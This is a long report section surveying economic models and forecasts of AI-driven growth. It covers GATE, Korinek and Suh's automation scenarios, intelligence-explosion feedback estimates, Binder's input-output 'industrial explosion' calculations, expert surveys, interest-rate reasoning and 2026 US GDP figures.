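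Several of Davidson's inputs now look too slow. He assumed that investment would surge around 2034, and his median simulation had AI doing much of the research on AI by about 2040. Alan Chan and colleagues, including Davidson, report in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that by September 2026 AI companies were already deploying more capital, relative to US output, than the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme combined. They expect AI to automate most AI research within a few years. Their doubling time for AI software is 4.5 months, much shorter than the estimates of 10 and 16 months that Davidson had cited. Newer models have also moved away from his single scale, because an AI system can improve faster at research than at other tasks.

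### Why growth surges early in Epoch's model

*GATE* (2025) presents Epoch AI's model connecting AI development to the whole economy. The model combines an account of how computing power improves AI, a rule for which tasks AI can automate, and a growth model in which people choose how much to invest. Investment pays for chips and research, which let AI automate more tasks, and the extra output funds more investment.

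Potlogea and Ho (2025) report in *AI and explosive growth redux* that growth accelerated much sooner than they expected. In the default simulation, growth can exceed 20% a year when AI has automated 30% of tasks, and it passes 30% a year when AI has automated 50–70% of them.

The result is consistent with the theory of weak links. GATE's default elasticity of substitution between tasks is about 0.6, which allows large gains even while most tasks still need people. The next table shows how much the economy's combined labour input could increase if AI did its share of tasks in unlimited quantity (own calculation).

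| Share of tasks AI does | Maximum labour input if displaced workers move to the remaining tasks | Maximum if they cannot move |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2.5 times | 1.7 times |
| 50% | 5.8 times | 2.9 times |
| 70% | 21 times | 6.4 times |
| 90% | 345 times | 35 times |

These are limits on the level of labour input, so the growth rate depends on how quickly the economy approaches them. If AI took thirty years to automate 30% of tasks, that would add at most about 3% a year to labour input. Growth is much faster in GATE because automation takes only a few years.

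Automation is so fast in the model because investment in AI is enormous. Workers worldwide earn about $50 trillion a year, and much of this would go to AI if it could do all their work. GATE therefore calculates that the world should have invested $25 trillion in AI in 2025, or 24% of world output. By comparison, OpenAI's Stargate project was a $500 billion commitment. In the default simulation, the world economy grows by 23% in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho themselves consider extremely unlikely.

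Potlogea and Ho tried to slow growth in the model by assuming that AI developers captured only part of the value they created, that investors saw a 50% chance that AI could never do more than 30% of tasks, and that displaced workers could not move to other tasks. With all three assumptions, growth was still 12% a year when AI had automated 40% of tasks, and it became explosive around the point of full automation. Much stricter limits from essential tasks also usually failed to prevent a large acceleration within five years. Potlogea and Ho conclude that these limits are overrated.

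This is good evidence that weak links alone don't rule out explosive growth, but weaker evidence about how soon growth would accelerate. The first two changes together cut the initial investment only from 24% of world output to around 15%, still far more than anyone was spending. Potlogea and Ho suggest that the world may be investing too little, but they accept that their model may be missing something that investors can see. The model includes no explicit delay for firms to adopt the technology, and it omits the robots needed for manual work. It also omits growth in total factor productivity, which would make output grow faster.

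The slower version may be more useful to people who have to adapt. In it, the economy grows 12% a year, about as fast as East Asia did in its best years, while people still do most tasks.

### How the hardest tasks determine when automation ends

In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) assume a pace of automation and vary the difficulty of the tasks. They divide human work into very small tasks and rank them by complexity, which they suggest measuring by the computing power a machine needs to do each one. Machines can do every task below a complexity threshold, which rises exponentially, as computing power has. At the start, machines can do 61% of tasks.

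If human tasks have a maximum complexity, the automation threshold eventually passes it and machines can do every task. Korinek and Suh argue that there may be such a maximum because the human brain has finite computing power. Without a maximum, some tasks always remain for people, as they would if society chose to keep human judges or priests.

| Scenario | When machines can do everything | Output growth | Wages |
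|---|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Never | About 2% a year | Keep rising |
| Baseline | After 20 years | Eventually 18% a year | Rise slightly, then collapse |
| Aggressive | After 5 years | Eventually 18% a year | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Burst of automation, then slow progress | Never | Slower after the burst | Collapse, then grow again from about year 9 |

The periods of 5 and 20 years are assumptions, taken from a range that the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton gave in 2023. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) describes the distribution of task complexity as the main difference between the scenarios. Nobody has measured that distribution, so the model is better for exploring consequences than for predicting dates.

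The 18% figure doesn't depend on whether automation takes 5 or 20 years. Once machines can do everything, long-run growth in the model is

(output per unit of capital − depreciation − impatience) / reluctance to postpone consumption

With Korinek and Suh's values, this is (0.5 − 0.1 − 0.04) / 2, or 18%. Their equations also imply that households save 56% of income on this path, up from about a quarter at the start of the simulation. If they continued to save a quarter, long-run growth would be only 2.5% a year even with complete automation, because most of the savings would go on replacing worn-out machines (own calculations). Households in the model save more because investment earns far higher returns, but real households and governments might not more than double their saving, even if AI can do the work.

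Natural resources could also limit growth. Korinek and Suh tested a case in which minerals or other fixed resources account for 10% of income, and output eventually stopped growing. But growth in the model can rise without limit if machines also do research.

The scenarios also show that wages could fall before machines can do every task. As machines spread across more tasks, there is less capital for each task, and eventually one more machine is worth the same as one more worker. With the initial amount of capital, this happens when machines can do 82% of tasks (own calculation). Investment raises that threshold, so whether wages fall depends on whether automation or investment grows faster.

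### How AI research could speed itself up

None of these three models describes in much detail what happens if AI research is automated long before other work. The AI research feedback loop would then improve AI software without waiting for the economy to build more chips. Researchers measure the loop's strength by *r*, the ratio *λ*/*β* from the growth models applied to AI software. It is the number of times software quality doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. Once AI does all the research, progress accelerates only if *r* exceeds 1.

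Suppose that developers have put in 100 units of research so far, and *r* is 1.5. Doubling the quality of the software takes another 59 units, and doubling it again takes a further 93. But after the first doubling, twice as many AI researchers can run on the same chips, so the second doubling takes less time than the first. If *r* is 0.7, the two doublings take 169 and 455 units, so the second takes longer even with twice as many researchers (own calculation).

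Chan and colleagues use estimates of *r* by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, which have central values from 1.2 to 1.9 across three areas of AI research. Their result of a tenfold acceleration within about 1.5 years of full automation depends on *r* staying at these levels and nothing else limiting progress. Progress that takes a year at today's pace would then take about five weeks.

The acceleration might not happen at all, since two of the three estimates have 90% intervals that include values below 1. Ho and Whitfill measured research effort by counting authors of published papers, and their data come from a period when computing power was also growing very fast. Some of the progress they attribute to research may have come from bigger computers, which would make *r* lower than estimated. But the estimates mostly leave out improvements made after the main training run, and including them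 could make *r* higher.

The figure of 1.5 years also depends on the assumption that doubling the number of researchers would make progress 2.6 times as fast. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* and *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* assume that doubling the number of researchers would at most double the speed, since researchers sometimes duplicate each other's work. The next table shows the results if the speed exactly doubles and the first doubling time is still 4.5 months (own calculation).

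| *r* | Length of each doubling compared with the one before | Years until progress is ten times faster | Total improvement in software by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 135% | Never | – |
| 1.07 | 96% | 7.6 | 2 quadrillion times |
| 1.2 | 89% | 3.1 | 1 million times |
| 1.4 | 82% | 1.9 | 3,000 times |
| 1.9 | 72% | 1.2 | 130 times |

An *r* only slightly above 1 is therefore enough for acceleration in theory but probably not in practice. Software would have to improve by an implausible amount before progress became ten times faster, and *r* would probably fall below 1 before then as developers approached physical limits.

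### Efficiency, computing power and time as limits

Karthik Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* adds a reason why *r* may be close to 1. It separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do, from efficiency, the amount of research each chip produces on those tasks, whereas most models of the loop assume that enough copies of a mediocre AI researcher can replace a brilliant one. If only efficiency improves, human researchers still limit progress, and if only capability improves, the same chips are spread across more tasks without adding any researchers. So the loop accelerates only if both improve quickly enough.

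His central estimates of the return to research effort are 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency. He simulated the model many times with different plausible inputs, and progress accelerated indefinitely in 49% of cases. That share was 0% among the fifth of cases with the slowest efficiency progress and 85% among the fifth with the fastest, so better data on efficiency would help more than better data on anything else in the model. The model covers only the chips that run AI researchers, not those needed for experiments or for training new systems.

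Experiments could be the more serious constraint, because extra AI researchers may lack the computing power to test their ideas. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Cheryl Wu estimated how easily researchers can replace computing power, using data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for 2014 to 2024. When they measured total research computing power, they found an elasticity of substitution of 2.58, which means that researchers can easily replace it. When they instead measured how many experiments a company could run at the scale of its largest models, the elasticity was about zero, which means that extra researchers don't help without more experiments.

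The two versions differ because computing power became much cheaper, but the largest models grew so much that a full-size experiment cost more. The right version depends on whether researchers can learn enough from small experiments, and 27 observations of four companies can't settle that. Whitfill and Wu also had to assume that every company always used one third as much computing power for research as for training. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites a later estimate that experiments used 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing power in 2024. A different constant ratio wouldn't change Whitfill and Wu's result, but a ratio that changed over time would.

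Each round of the loop also takes time. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Toby Ord describes a simple case in which computers double in speed after two years and also do the research for the next doubling. The second doubling takes one year, the third takes six months, and speed becomes infinite after four years. If no doubling can take less than three months, speed never becomes infinite. After 3.75 years, growth settles at one doubling every three months, or sixteenfold a year (own calculation). Ord shows that progress can only become infinite if the time for each round falls towards zero. Even if it doesn't, progress can still accelerate enormously if each round brings bigger gains than the last.

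Large training runs now take three months or more. If progress became ten times faster, software would double in quality roughly every two weeks, so each such run would have to produce a hundredfold improvement to keep pace (own calculation). Developers could avoid this by repeatedly improving an existing model, which takes less time, but Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how far that approach can go.

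### How strong the loop is now

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham and eight co-authors ask whether AI could already accelerate its own progress without more human researchers or computing power. They measure AI's abilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. They calculate that the acceleration would become self-sustaining if each extra point on the index made AI research at least 15% more productive. Using AI engineers' reports of how much faster they work, they estimate that the actual gain per point has been about 9% since the launch of coding agents. This gain has been rising recently, so they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

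The calculation is rough, partly because engineers may misjudge how much AI helps them. But even a loop too weak to sustain itself can speed up progress a lot. If the loop stayed at 60% of the required strength, as 9% out of 15% implies, AI software would eventually improve about 2.5 times as fast as it would without AI's help. At 90%, it would improve ten times as fast (own calculation). In both cases, the extra speed would last only as long as companies kept adding researchers or computing power.

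It is hard to tell from the pace of progress whether AI self-improvement has become self-sustaining. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) uses a number similar to the reproduction number of a disease to measure whether improvements grow or fade from one generation of AI to the next. Progress can be fast while this number is below one, and the number can rise above one before anyone notices an acceleration.

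A self-sustaining loop could also stop. Cunningham and co-authors expect AI to help most with the parts of research where it is easy to check whether a change worked. If software already runs at 50% of its maximum efficiency, AI can make it at most twice as fast. Progress would surge, then slow as the parts of research that AI had not improved held it back.

### Why faster AI progress may not mean faster growth

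The loop depends on AI that is good at AI research, whereas economic output depends on AI that is good at many kinds of work. Cunningham and co-authors call these narrow and broad capabilities. AI might become far better at coding, mathematics and improving algorithms, where computers can check the answers quickly, while improving slowly at jobs where feedback is scarce or expensive. Progress in AI software would then accelerate without much effect on economic growth. The loop could still strengthen without rapid growth in the whole economy, because an AI company could earn enough extra revenue to buy more chips.

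Models of the loop and models of the economy aren't interchangeable. In GATE, software can become thousands of times more efficient within a year only if the world economy also grows by more than 1,000% a year, whereas Chan and colleagues' calculation doesn't include the economy. Chan and colleagues think that even AI far more capable than people might not greatly accelerate technological progress, because experiments, new supply chains and regulatory approval all take time.

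The earlier table of labour input shows roughly how much the speed of adoption matters. Suppose that the loop quickly produces unlimited AI labour for half of all tasks, and displaced workers move to the other half. Labour input then rises to at most 5.8 times its original level, however much further the software improves. If firms take two years to put all of this AI labour to use, labour input grows by about 140% a year, compared with 19% if they take ten years and 6% if they take thirty (own calculation).

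## Input-output calculations of how fast physical production could multiply

Even if AI could do every job, the economy would still need steel, buildings and electricity to make more machines. Researchers can use official records of what each industry buys from the others to estimate how quickly the economy could produce all of these. Damon Binder, a researcher at the funder Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), does this in *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), a series of posts about an economy in which machines have replaced all human labour. He finds that physical output could eventually double about once a year, but that the first doubling would probably take four or five years.

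### How an input-output table gives a maximum growth rate

An input-output table shows how much each industry buys from every other, such as the ore, electricity and machining that go into a dollar's worth of aluminium. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s and used it in 1945 to predict US steel needs for 1950. His prediction was right to within a couple of percentage points, according to Binder's summary for general readers, *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026). Companion tables list the equipment and buildings that each industry owns.

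The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how fast such an economy can grow if it reinvests everything. Suppose a firm owns $100 of machines, which make $90 of new machines a year. The firm spends $20 of that on materials and $10 on replacing worn-out machines. If the machines do all the work, the firm pays no wages, so it can add the remaining $60 to its stock and grow by 60% a year.

For a whole economy, the same accounting gives

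*x* = *Ax* + *Dx* + *gBx*

where *x* lists the output of every industry and *g* is the growth rate. *A* gives the materials that each industry uses up, *D* the replacements for worn-out capital, and *B* the equipment and buildings it needs per unit of annual output. The maximum growth rate requires one particular mix of industries, in which all of them grow equally fast and none runs short of supplies. Workers don't appear in the equation because robots and computers are simply more equipment.

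### The maximum rate with today's techniques

Binder uses US tables for 2017, which cover 398 industries, and assumes that every industry keeps its current techniques. A robot body costs $30,000 and replaces about four workers, because it works day and night. A server costing $425,000, including its share of the data centre, replaces the mental work of about 130 workers. Together they cost about $11,000 per worker replaced (own calculation), which is less than the $15,000 at which Erdil and Besiroglu's model produces 30% growth.

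The next table shows how many years physical output takes to double at the maximum rate, calculated for this report from Binder's growth rates. Each row adds another cost to those above it. Round-the-clock use still allows for maintenance.

| Costs included | Equipment used as now | Equipment used round the clock |
|---|---|---|
| None (free labour) | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| Robots and computers | 1.2 | 0.9 |
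| Poorer ores and costlier energy | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| Construction delays | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| People consume part of output | 3.0 | 2.2 |

Consumption makes the biggest difference. The bottom row uses a standard model of saving, which roughly halves the growth rate. If equipment is used as it is now, output then grows by about 26% a year, slightly below the threshold for explosive growth (own calculation).

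In Binder's results, a tenfold increase in the cost of machine labour lengthens the doubling time from 1.2 to 2.1 years if equipment is used as it is now. This is a significant slowdown, although his summary says that even a tenfold increase would not significantly affect growth. His cost estimate could be off by a factor of ten, because estimates of the computing power needed to match a human brain range over four orders of magnitude.

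### Why the first doubling takes longer

Today's economy makes too few of the right goods to start growing at the maximum rate. Machinery is 1.1% of US output but would be 17% in the fastest-growing mix of industries. Construction would rise from 5% to 20%, and basic metals from 0.6% to 7%. Robots would make up only 1.4%.

A simple calculation shows how much this delays growth. Suppose investors put a fraction *f* of the existing economy's output into a fully automated part, which reinvests everything it makes and grows at rate *g*. If a unit of annual output requires *k* units of capital, total output has doubled after

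(1/*g*) × ln(1 + *gk*/*f*)

years. About 13% of US output currently goes into physical capital, and investing all of it this way would double output in about five years. Investing only 0.1% would still do so in about twelve. If *g* is 0.6 and *k* is 3, for example, the formula gives 4.5 and 12.5 years (own calculation). Cutting investment to a 130th adds only eight years because the automated part then needs seven more doublings, which take 14 months each.

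This calculation treats all capital as interchangeable, so Binder also built a model with 71 industries. In it, a planner decides how much each industry produces and invests while keeping consumption at its present level. Binder measures progress by energy output because every industry needs energy, and energy is the slowest essential industry to expand, whereas machinery and metals double within months.

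| Energy output relative to today | Equipment used as now | Equipment used round the clock |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 4.3 years | 2.4 years |
| 4 times | 6.2 years | 3.8 years |
| 8 times | 7.7 years | 4.9 years |

If machine labour were free, the first doubling would take 4.1 years instead of 4.3, so the cost of robots hardly affects the start of the transition. Running existing equipment for longer hours helps much more, as it did in the American war economy. Converting old buildings and equipment to new uses would save at most a few months, because most of them are still used for things people need, and houses are of little use for building factories.

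The number of robots in the model passes 20 million around year four and reaches the hundreds of millions by year eight if equipment runs round the clock. Binder compares this with an Epoch AI supply-chain study, which found that factories could plausibly make 5–15 million humanoid robots a year by 2030 if demand rose very sharply, so the early robot figures are ambitious but not obviously impossible.

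### Construction delays and saving

The 2.4-year figure assumes that new factories start producing as soon as someone pays for them, but most take one to two years to build. Tesla built its Shanghai factory in 168 days, which is about the best so far for a plant of that size. The average delay between using materials and starting production is roughly half the construction time, because builders use the materials throughout construction.

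Binder thinks robot crews working day and night could cut the average delay across all equipment and buildings to 0.3–0.5 years. The next table shows how delays and saving together affect the first doubling of energy output when equipment is used round the clock.

| Share of output invested | No delay | Half-year delay | One-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.6 years | 4.3 years | 5.8 years |
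| 30% | 3.8 years | 5.3 years | 6.7 years |

He considers four to five years most plausible, and a little under seven years a cautious estimate. Even the cautious estimate assumes that factories everywhere run day and night and that investment rises a lot, since US private investment is now about 18% of output. Investing more than about 70% of output doesn't help, because the industries that make machinery and buildings can't expand any faster.

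With 50% of output invested and a half-year delay, energy output doubles in 4.3 years and doubles again in another 2.3 years. This means it grows by an average of about 17% a year during the first doubling, similar to US growth in the fastest years of the Second World War, and about 35% a year during the second (own calculation).

### Whether the path is a slow takeoff

If energy output stands in for total output, this case is a slow takeoff in Christiano's sense. Output doubles within about four years before any two-year doubling begins, so the path passes both his four-year and eight-year tests. The case with round-the-clock use, fixed consumption and no delays passes only the four-year test, because a two-year doubling begins within about a year of full automation, when output has not yet doubled over the preceding eight years (own calculation from Binder's figures).

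However, Christiano's tests use the value of world output, and Binder deliberately doesn't convert physical output into GDP. If machine-made goods became very cheap, their share of spending could fall, as it did for British industry, so physical output could double every year while measured GDP growth stayed well below 100%. Binder argues that physical output is the better guide to military power, employment and material abundance.

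### Davidson and Hadshar's faster first stage

In *The industrial explosion*, which they call a rough research note, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) argue that AI directing human workers could raise physical output tenfold within a few years, before robots take over the physical work. A tenfold rise would mean growth of 58% a year if it took five years, or 115% a year if it took three (own calculation).

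This is much faster than the start of Binder's path, even though he assumes unlimited machine labour. His path starts more slowly because he holds techniques fixed, while they expect AI to make production far more efficient. Existing differences between factories suggest that better management alone wouldn't produce a tenfold gain. In a typical US manufacturing industry, a plant at the 90th percentile produces about 50% more from the same inputs than the average plant, and Binder estimates that AI could close only about a third of that gap. Most of a tenfold gain would have to come from new technology or from much more equipment, and the equipment would take time to build.

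The two estimates are closer for the next stage, in which robots build robots. *The industrial explosion* reports that the number of robots in the world most recently took six years to double. It tentatively estimates that self-replicating robots could double in about a year with present physical technology. Binder gets a similar doubling time with a different method, which makes the figure more credible as a long-run rate. Both methods assume that AI has solved the problem of controlling the robots.

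### Assumptions that make the path too fast

Grilo (2026), in *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, objects that Binder shows an industrial explosion is possible but says very little about how likely it is. That description is fair, because the calculations find the fastest path that industry's physical requirements allow.

A real economy would grow more slowly, partly because full automation wouldn't happen all at once. Binder replies that if people still had to do one task in twenty, production could grow twentyfold before it needed more workers, because people could move from the automated tasks to the remaining one. But this requires everyone to retrain for that task. If nobody could, the shortage of workers for it would stop almost all growth, because his tables assume fixed techniques. Industry could partly make up for the delay of a gradual rollout by starting to expand machinery output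 before automation was complete.

Another optimistic assumption is that the planner knows exactly which industries to expand and never builds a factory too early or in the wrong place. Real investors have to guess, and they may invest much less than would be optimal in a model, as they have compared with GATE. But competition could increase investment. If two countries both had an economy that could grow at 0.8 a year, and one reinvested everything while the other reinvested half, the first would produce about twice as much after two years. Governments that feared falling behind might accept much lower consumption.

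Assuming fixed consumption also overstates the speed of growth. If consumption instead starts growing at a moderate rate after a year, the first doubling of energy output takes 3.2 years rather than 2.4. Demand probably wouldn't limit the first three doublings, provided that people could afford the goods. Some critics doubt that people would want enough goods to justify such growth, but Binder estimates that giving everyone the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output.

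Permits could matter more. Forethought's *How fast is post-AGI growth*, a podcast interview with Binder, describes roughly annual doubling as holding even under heavy regulation. The long-run rate is fairly robust if regulation only delays buildings. With equipment used round the clock, an average delay of two years, equivalent to about four years of construction, lengthens the doubling time from 0.9 to 1.4 years. But delays have a much larger effect on the first doubling. If the pattern in the table above continued, an average delay of two years for all equipment and buildings would lengthen the first doubling to about nine years with 50% of output invested (own calculation). Governments could also refuse permits altogether, and we can't predict that from an input-output table.

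Raw materials are a smaller problem, apart from oil. Digging up poorer metal ores would barely reduce the growth rate, because mining is a small part of the economy. But building enough capital for an economy four times as large would use up most of the world's remaining oil, and burning coal instead would do enormous damage to the climate. Running everything on nuclear power, or on solar power with four hours of battery storage, would lengthen the doubling time to about 1.4 or 1.5 years at the costs projected for 2030, though Binder accepts that four hours of storage isn't enough for a reliable supply. Factories for advanced chips are also hard to expand quickly. Binder doubts that this would hold growth back, but he hasn't investigated chip production in detail.

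### Better techniques would shorten the path

Assuming fixed techniques, by contrast, lengthens the estimated doubling time. Industry now uses expensive equipment to save on labour, and it builds offices and driver's cabs for people. If machine labour were cheap, some older methods that used more workers and less equipment would become attractive again. Binder lets industries choose among techniques they have used since 1947, leave out facilities for people, and build cheaper equipment that wears out sooner. The doubling time at the maximum rate then falls to between four and eight months. He is less confident in this range because it combines several uncertain adjustments.

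New technology might speed up energy production even more. In the fourth part of *The AI industrial explosion*, Binder designs a minimal solar power system whose parts last one year instead of 25. By his estimate, it could double in ten days to a month, including the factories that make it and the time spent moving materials between them. The design depends on a type of solar cell that nobody yet makes on a large scale. It would also remove only the energy limit on growth. Robots, vehicles and chips have much longer supply chains, and Binder thinks these could limit growth instead.

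## Forecasts of growth and what current statistics show

Few forecasters expect growth anywhere near the rates in these calculations, and official statistics don't show it yet. The US economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, fast for a rich country, but it grew much more slowly in the previous three quarters. Investment in AI is growing several times faster than the economy, but most of the economy consists of other things.

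### What economists and AI experts expect

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey that the Forecasting Research Institute helped to run between October 2025 and February 2026. The respondents were 69 economists, 52 AI experts from industry and policy, 38 "superforecasters" with a record of unusually accurate predictions, and 401 members of the public. They forecast average annual growth in US output for 2025–2029 and 2045–2049. They also forecast growth assuming "rapid" AI progress, in which, by the end of 2030, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks and does them as cheaply and reliably as people do now.

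The table gives each group's median forecast, except for the first row, which gives the average. Respondents see a 10% chance of growth faster than their "high case".

| | Economists | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of rapid AI progress | 14% | 16% | 13% |
| Growth 2025–2029 | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| Growth 2025–2029 with rapid AI progress | 3.3% | 3.7% | 3.7% |
| Growth 2045–2049 | 2.5% | 3.0% | 2.5% |
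| High case for 2045–2049 | 5.0% | 5.3% | 5.0% |
| Growth 2045–2049 with rapid AI progress | 3.5% | 5.3% | 4.0% |
| High case for 2045–2049 with rapid AI progress | 7.0% | 9.3% | 7.0% |

Government agencies and private forecasters typically expect growth of 2.0% in the medium run and 1.7% in the long run, so these economists are slightly more optimistic. But no group's median forecast comes close to 30%, even with rapid AI progress.

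About a quarter of the AI experts forecast growth of 10% or more for 2045–2049 if AI progress is rapid, and about a quarter put their high case at 16% or above. A few respondents thought there was at least a 10% chance of catastrophe by 2050 and entered −100% as their low case. A separate panel run by the institute gave similar results. The median forecast among its 126 AI experts was 6.0% for 2045–2049 with rapid progress, with a high case of 10.1%.

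The economists' forecast of 3.5% growth is hard to reconcile with models in which growth passes 30% once AI does most tasks. They mainly expect firms to adopt AI slowly, as happened with electricity and personal computers, and some mention ageing populations, trade wars and shortages of energy and chips. Yet the later period begins about fifteen years after AI reaches these abilities. They also expect 55% of adults to be working or looking for work in 2050 if AI progresses rapidly, compared with 62% now, so they evidently don't think AI will replace most workers, even if it could do most of their tasks.

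The forecasts also leave out the years from 2030 to 2044. One economist pointed out that if firms adopted AI mostly between 2040 and 2045, growth would be lower afterwards. A burst of very fast growth in the 2030s could therefore make the country many times richer without raising either forecast. Five-year averages can also hide an acceleration. Growth of 3%, 4%, 7%, 14% and 28% in successive years averages about 11% (own calculation).

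Cunningham argued in 2025 that people disagree about the economics of AI mainly because they disagree about how capable it will become. But Karger and colleagues found that their experts' long-run forecasts differed mostly because the experts disagreed about the economic effects of very capable AI. More capable AI systems might therefore not change many economists' minds unless firms also used them to produce much more.

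The sample may not represent experts in general. Only 147 of the 4,866 experts invited (3%) completed the survey, which took eight hours on average. The economists' answers were weighted by experience and location, but this can't correct for any particular interest in AI among those who responded. The superforecasters earned their reputation mainly on geopolitical questions, and nobody has a track record of forecasting growth 25 years ahead.

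### What interest rates can reveal

Financial markets provide another kind of forecast. The economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish argue that if investors expected AI to cause explosive growth soon, long-term real interest rates (interest rates minus expected inflation) would be high. People who expect to be much richer in ten years have less reason to save now and more reason to borrow. The same would be true if they expected AI to kill everyone, because their savings would then be worthless.

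A standard formula for the real interest rate is

*r* = *ρ* + *γg*

where *ρ* is impatience, *γ* is reluctance to postpone consumption and *g* is the expected growth of consumption per person. If *ρ* is 1%, *γ* is 1 and consumption grows by 2% a year, the real rate is 3%. With growth of 30%, it would be 31%.

Investors may consider explosive growth possible without thinking it likely. Suppose they see a 10% chance that consumption growth jumps to 30% five years from now, and otherwise expect it to stay at 2%. The ten-year real interest rate would then be about 3.8%, only 0.8 percentage points higher than if they ruled out the jump. If they saw a 50% chance, the rate would be 7.7% (own calculations).

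A gradual acceleration would also have a small effect at first. On the hyperbolic path from 3% to 30% in thirty years, growth is only 4.3% after ten years. Even if investors were certain of this path, the ten-year rate would be just 0.6 points higher than with constant growth, assuming a constant population (own calculation). A small rise in the ten-year rate could therefore mean that investors see a small chance of a sudden takeoff or that they are confident of a slow one. Longer-term bonds would help tell the two apart.

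The interest rate on ten-year US government bonds rose by about one percentage point in the year to autumn 2026, according to The National Memo's *Third-Quarter Growth Driven By AI Bubble Still Leaves Economy Vulnerable*. That rate is nominal, so it includes compensation for expected inflation. Prices rose by 3.6% over the year to September, as Daily Sabah's *US economy grows at 3.4% in Q3, beating estimates* (2026) reports, and the Federal Reserve raised its interest rate that month for the first time in three years. Yields on inflation-protected bonds are a better measure of real rates because they exclude expected inflation.

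The National Memo article describes a general view that AI spending caused most of the rise, but suggests that investors may simply expect the Federal Reserve to keep rates higher. Even if AI spending was the main cause, heavy borrowing to build data centres can push up interest rates whether or not faster growth follows. Reuters' *US economy expands 3.4% in Q3 as consumer spending, AI investment rise* reports that technology firms have borrowed huge sums for data centres over the past year.

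Low real interest rates wouldn't rule out explosive growth. Workers who feared losing their jobs to AI might save more, which would push rates down. If most of the gains went to a few people, other savers would have no reason to expect their own consumption to rise. Investors who expected rapid growth might buy shares in AI companies instead of betting on interest rates. Investors could also be wrong about future growth.

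### US growth in 2026

The US Bureau of Economic Analysis first estimated third-quarter growth at 3.4%, then raised this to 4.3% on 25 November. These rates assume the quarter's pace lasts a full year, so output rose by about 1.1% between the second and third quarters (The Rio Times, *US Third Quarter Growth Revised Up to 4.3%*, 2026). On the same annualized basis, growth was only 0.2% in the last quarter of 2025 (Brown, *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, 2026), then 2.5% in the first quarter and 2.2% in the second (Anadolu Agency, *ABD ekonomisi üçüncü çeyrekte yüzde 4,3 büyüdü*, 2026).

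US output grew about 2.3% over these four quarters (own calculation). That is almost the same as the 2021–2025 average of 2.4% a year, so the third quarter alone is poor evidence of an acceleration. Short-term estimates point to growth slowing to 2.9% in the fourth quarter (Chinn, 2026, *Upward Revision in GDP, “Core GDP”*). The IMF also expects world growth to be lower in 2026 than in 2025.

Early GDP figures are also unreliable. Just before the first estimate for the third quarter, economists polled by Reuters forecast growth of between 1.0% and 4.2%, and the revised figure is higher than all of their forecasts. According to Economist Writing Every Day's *What Will the GDP Report Say Tomorrow?*, forecasts for the last quarter of 2025 were well above 2%, but the first estimate was 1.4% and a later one was 0.5%. The latest figure is below 0.5%.

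The revision to the third quarter of 2026 came largely from new data on software prices. Statisticians use prices to estimate how much of a rise in spending reflects a larger quantity of goods, which is especially difficult for products that change quickly. If AI makes software much better or cheaper, measured growth will depend a lot on how statisticians adjust for those changes.

Productivity growth should eventually show whether AI lets the economy produce more with the same workers and equipment. In the data that Karger and colleagues used, US output per hour grew by 1.9% a year in the five years to 2025, and total factor productivity grew by 1.0%. The economists in their study expect annual growth of 2.0% and 1.2%, respectively, for 2025–2029. If AI progresses rapidly, they expect 3.2% and 2.0%. Output per hour grew almost that fast during the computer boom of the late 1990s, so even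 the rapid scenario looks more like that boom than an industrial revolution.

### How much growth comes from AI investment

Investment in information-processing equipment grew at an annual rate of 37.4% in the first estimate for the third quarter, according to Boston 25 News' *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter* (2026). Software investment grew by 9.6% and research and development by 7.5%. One part of the economy was already growing faster than the 30% threshold for explosive growth, while the whole economy grew at 3.4%.

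Spending on computers, communications equipment, data centres, software and research made up about 8% of US output but 37% of its growth in the first nine months of 2025, according to Barron's calculations that 余 reports in *AI拉動效應放緩 第3季對美國GDP貢獻度創今年最低*. Growth averaged 2.1% over that period and would have been about 1.5% without this spending. Removing 37% of that growth would leave 1.3% (own calculation), so these figures are approximate. The share of growth also changes quickly, and was only 14% in the third quarter.

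These figures probably overstate AI's direct contribution, because they include software and research unrelated to AI. The United States also imports many of its chips. If a company spends $100 on a server and $80 goes to imported parts, investment rises by $100 but US output rises by only $20. AI projects also take construction workers away from other buildings. The National Memo article reports that investment in structures other than data centres has fallen since the start of 2025. However, the article also attributes much of the growth in consumer spending to gains in share prices, which the AI boom has helped to raise. The Barron's calculation leaves out this indirect effect.

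AI investment adds to growth only while it keeps rising. If it rose from 2% to 3% of output in a year, it could raise growth by up to one percentage point. If it then stayed at 3%, it would add almost nothing the next year. Sustained fast growth would have to come from what people produce with the new data centres.

Supply is already limiting how quickly companies can build. Computer prices rose at an annual rate of 13.1% in the third quarter of 2026 after falling for decades, according to The National Memo. Many growth models assume that computing power keeps getting cheaper, so if prices rose for a long period, growth would accelerate more slowly than they predict.

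### More AI use than extra output

The share of US firms using AI rose from about 18% in November 2025 to 22% in July 2026, based on the same Census Bureau question. If it kept rising by the same number of percentage points each year, it would reach 90% in about eleven years. If it followed the S-shaped curve common for new technologies, it would take about nine years (own calculations). Both results are close to Davidson's guess that AI would take ten years to spread through the economy.

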